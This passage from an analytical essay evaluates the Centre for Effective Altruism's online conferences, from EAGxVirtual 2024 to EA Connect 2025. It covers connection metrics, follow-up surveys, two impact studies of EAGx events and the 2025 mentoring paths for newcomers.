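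These are not EAGxVirtual's own scores, and Base and Labenz don't say whether the scores include that event. They describe their cost figure as an in-person average but don't label the other figures that way.

CEA's average of 9 connections probably either leaves out the online event or is an average across events instead of people. Li and colleagues count 2,866 people at EAGx events in 2024, separately from the virtual attendees. If the 1,230 online attendees made 3.7 connections each, as in 2022, an average of 9 across everyone would require more than 11 per person at the in-person events. That is implausibly high, since even EA Global attendees averaged between 9 and 10 that year. If CEA averaged across events, EAGxVirtual would be one of about eleven and would barely affect the result.

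Either way, these averages would probably overstate EAGxVirtual's results. CEA's two online conferences in 2020 had LTR scores of 7.82 and 8.44. The averages may not be accurate for a single in-person event either, since the Mexico City conference produced only about six connections per attendee.

### Follow-up surveys

CEA sends another survey three to four months after every EA Global and EAGx, asking attendees what resulted from the event. For EAGxVirtual 2024, that survey would have gone out between mid-February and mid-March 2025, so the December update could not have included any responses.

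Its success stories came from earlier events. Someone at the Austin conference heard about a chance to co-found an AI governance project and applied, and an employee of a national EA group hired an intern they had met at the Nordic conference. Base and Labenz gave these as examples of the impact they hope for, but did not estimate how common such outcomes are.

Only about 5–10% of attendees respond, which would be 62 to 123 people out of 1,230. If one attendee in a hundred found a job through the conference, that would be about 12 people, and at the usual response rate CEA would hear from about one of them. People with good news may be more likely to respond, which would help CEA find successes but make it harder to estimate the total number.

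Three or four months may also be too early to measure a conference's results. A commenter on the Australian case-control survey wrote that many of the most valuable results of conferences had come years after a first meeting. CEA staff replied that people often can't remember their conversations after three to six months, and that sending more surveys could tire them out. The commenter suggested that each post-event survey also ask about earlier conferences. This seems like a good solution, though it would miss people who never attend again.

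### Two studies of EAGx conferences

Two members of the organising committee ran the Australian survey around their own conference in Melbourne in September 2023. They surveyed attendees in the weeks before it and again about six months later. For comparison, they also surveyed people who did not attend, most of them recruited through EA Australia's mailing list and Facebook groups. Of the 65 attendees and 69 non-attendees who responded to the first survey, 38 and 40 respectively completed the second.

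The questions covered matters such as how many EA events people had attended, how much they had donated, how they ranked eight causes and when they had last volunteered, but not what they thought of the conference. The researchers then compared how much each group had changed. This allows for different starting levels, since attendees began with an average of 12.9 EA friends and the others with 4.9. But the comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the conference.

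Of 20 numerical measures, only donations showed a significant difference. Attendees' donations over six months rose by A$43 on average, while non-attendees' fell by A$1,263. The researchers doubted that the conference caused the difference. Australia's tax year ends in June, so the first survey would have counted an annual donation made just before then, and the second would have missed it. When they removed the likely annual donors, the gap shrank from A$1,306 to A$341 and was no longer significant.

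Besides the small sample, commenters raised the more basic problem that a before-and-after survey could miss a real benefit. Most people at an EAGx may already have a fairly stable level of involvement, and if conferences keep that level from falling, the survey would find no change. The researchers answered that a fading benefit should still be stronger in the six months after a conference than in the six months before it. That reply is fair for short-lived effects, but a benefit that lasts for years would be present in both periods.

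This objection is weaker for first-time attendees, who have no earlier conference to sustain them. Two commenters said their first EAGx had affected them more than later ones. The survey results were not analysed separately for first-timers, so the null result provides little evidence about newcomers, whom EAGxVirtual was especially meant to help.

The survey was also too small to test CEA's reply that most of the value comes from a few people. If one attendee in ten benefited greatly, the sample of 38 would include only about four such people. Ollie Base's 2023 comparison of EAGx events with retreats gives CEA's view some support, since the three best stories from each event accounted for 20–55% of the impact he scored. But he acknowledged that his scale, which runs from 1 point to 50, partly builds in that result.

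Base's study covered five EAGx events and seven smaller retreats from the second half of 2022. He surveyed about 500 attendees and used what organisers told him to estimate how much of each programme's value would have existed without CEA's support. The figures in the last three rows of the table are adjusted for that estimate.

| Measure | EAGx events | Retreats |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees | 3,568 | 129 |
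| Cost per person | $880 | $1,573 |
| Connections per person | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Impactful connections per person | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Cost per additional connection | $152 | $310 |
| Cost per additional impactful connection | $378 | $797 |
| Cost per additional impact point | $1,219 | $1,711 |

People reported similar benefits from EAGx events and retreats, but EAGx events were cheaper, and Base was about 75% confident that they were more cost-effective. A commenter from EA Netherlands objected that the retreats in the comparison were unusually expensive, since the group's own retreats cost no more than €260 per person, excluding staff time. Base agreed that they were at the expensive end. The Dutch retreats produced fewer connections, 4.6 per person, but at that price they could easily be more cost-effective than the conferences.

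The Australian survey covered only an in-person conference, but Base's five EAGx events included EAGxVirtual 2022, which lowered the group's cost per person. If that edition had about 900 attendees at $80 each, the other four events cost roughly $1,150 per person. They would still be cheaper than the retreats, but by about a quarter instead of almost half.

Neither study included the 2024 edition, but an online conference of that size would suit a larger version of the Australian survey. About 14% of the Melbourne attendees completed both rounds of that survey. The same share of 1,230 people would be about 170, close to the 200 per group that a commenter had recommended. Online attendees might respond less often, and CEA would still need to recruit a comparison group.

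### CEA takes over the online conference

CEA ran the next online conference itself, on 5–7 December 2025, and named it EA Connect. When a reader asked whether this was just a rebranding, Sargent replied that the format would be very similar to EAGxVirtual's, but that CEA wanted to establish EA Connect as its own series.

There is no sign that the 2024 results prompted this. Base and Labenz's December 2024 update already listed an undated "EA Global: Virtual" among the four events the EA Global team would run in 2025. CEA may have seen some immediate feedback from November by then, but it had not sent the follow-up survey.

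Two weeks before EA Connect opened, more than 3,000 people had registered. CEA expected over 1,500 of them to be new to EA. Part of the growth probably came from easier registration, which was open to everyone and took about a minute. In 2024, people had to fill in an application that took 5 to 15 minutes and then register separately. CEA's marketing staff also promoted the event, and the speakers included Peter Singer, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The available figures don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

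### Different booking rights for newcomers

EA Connect put attendees on one of two "paths". Everyone could attend the talks, meetups and career fair, see all profiles and message anyone. But people on the Foundation Path could request one-to-one meetings through Swapcard only with mentors, while people on the Collaboration Path could book each other and, according to CEA's announcement, newcomers they wanted to help.

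CEA assigned people to paths based on their conference history. It announced that the Collaboration Path was for anyone accepted to an EA Global or EAGx conference between 2022 and 2025, whether or not they attended. The EA Connect website listed the years as 2024 to 2026, which would exclude someone last accepted in 2023.

Under either rule, people accepted to EAGxVirtual 2024 qualified as experienced. That conference had required no previous engagement with EA, so someone who had watched a single talk there could qualify a year later. A senior professional who had followed EA for years without applying to a conference would start on the Foundation Path. CEA invited people to email if they thought they were on the wrong path, but they had to know the paths existed to do so. At least one attendee had to look up what the Collaboration Path was because Swapcard didn't make it obvious.

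CEA gave two reasons for the design. It said attendees valued one-to-ones most at its events, and it added on the EA Connect website that newcomers at past conferences had gained more from structured mentoring than from "unguided peer networking". It gave no figures for the second claim and didn't name the conferences. The claim is plausible and fits the 2024 team's doubts about making one-to-ones the focus for newcomers. But newcomers can also help each other, especially if they live in the same region and have no local group. Under the new rules, newcomers had to arrange any private meeting by message.

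The scheme depended on having enough mentors. CEA recruited around 120 and set meetings at 15 minutes. For 1,500 newcomers to have one meeting each, the average mentor would need to hold 12.5 meetings, which would take just over three hours. That is manageable over a three-day weekend, but giving everyone a second meeting would bring the total to more than six hours per mentor. Solar and Sargent had also promised mentors they could decline requests, and time zones would rule out some pairs. CEA warned that some newcomers might not get a meeting.

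Fifteen minutes is long enough to recommend a course or a contact, but probably too short to work through a career decision. Giving more people a short conversation still seems the right choice, because many in the audience were taking their first serious look at EA.

### Results of EA Connect and the 2026 calendar

*Building sustainable momentum*, by CEA's chief executive, Zach (2026), called EA Connect a new "virtual outreach event" and the largest event CEA had ever run. Li and colleagues count 2,630 unique attendees at virtual events in 2025, 114% more than in 2024. They again don't name the events, but EA Connect must account for most of the attendees. If it accounts for all 2,630, at most 88% of registrants attended, and probably fewer, because registration stayed open after registrations passed 3,000.

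Attendance more than doubled, but it is unclear whether people got as much out of the event. CEA reported that in 2025 EA Global had its highest satisfaction score in four years, and gave no equivalent score for EA Connect. It also doesn't seem to have published how many newcomers met a mentor, which would be the most direct test of the two paths.

"Outreach" fairly describes how CEA classifies online conferences. Li and colleagues, in their model of the EA community's growth, put virtual attendees in the "Exploring EA" tier, along with people who click a link in the EA Newsletter. They put attendees of in-person EAGx events one tier higher, among people "actively involved". The exploring tier grew from about 47,000 people in 2024 to 58,000 in 2025, and the 1,400 extra virtual attendees can account for at most about an eighth of that increase.

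The model also includes a rough measure of later results. CEA uses public LinkedIn data to count people who took part in its programmes in the previous three calendar years and hold jobs it considers high-impact. Attendees of EAGxVirtual 2024 could therefore appear in the count until 2027. But CEA doesn't report them separately or claim that its programmes caused people to get these jobs.

Zach acknowledged that CEA still needed better monitoring and evaluation. Rory Fenton joined in January 2026 to lead that work. The following month, he told a reader that measuring career changes and donations was a top priority, but that he was still learning about the organisation.

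Before EA Connect, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had said it might hold separate events for newcomers and experienced members in 2026. On 27 October 2026, its page *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better* listed conferences up to May 2027, all in physical locations. CEA may have announced an online event elsewhere or added one later, but in 2025 it had given the date of its December conference by the end of August.

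The same list included four EA Summits in December 2026, starting in Paris on the 5th. These are one-day introductory events, and most attendees are new to EA. They could take over part of the online conference's role, but only for people who live near one or can travel. They are also much smaller: the nine summits in 2025 had 1,095 attendees in total, so CEA would need about 22 summits of that average size to match the 2,630 people at its virtual events that year.
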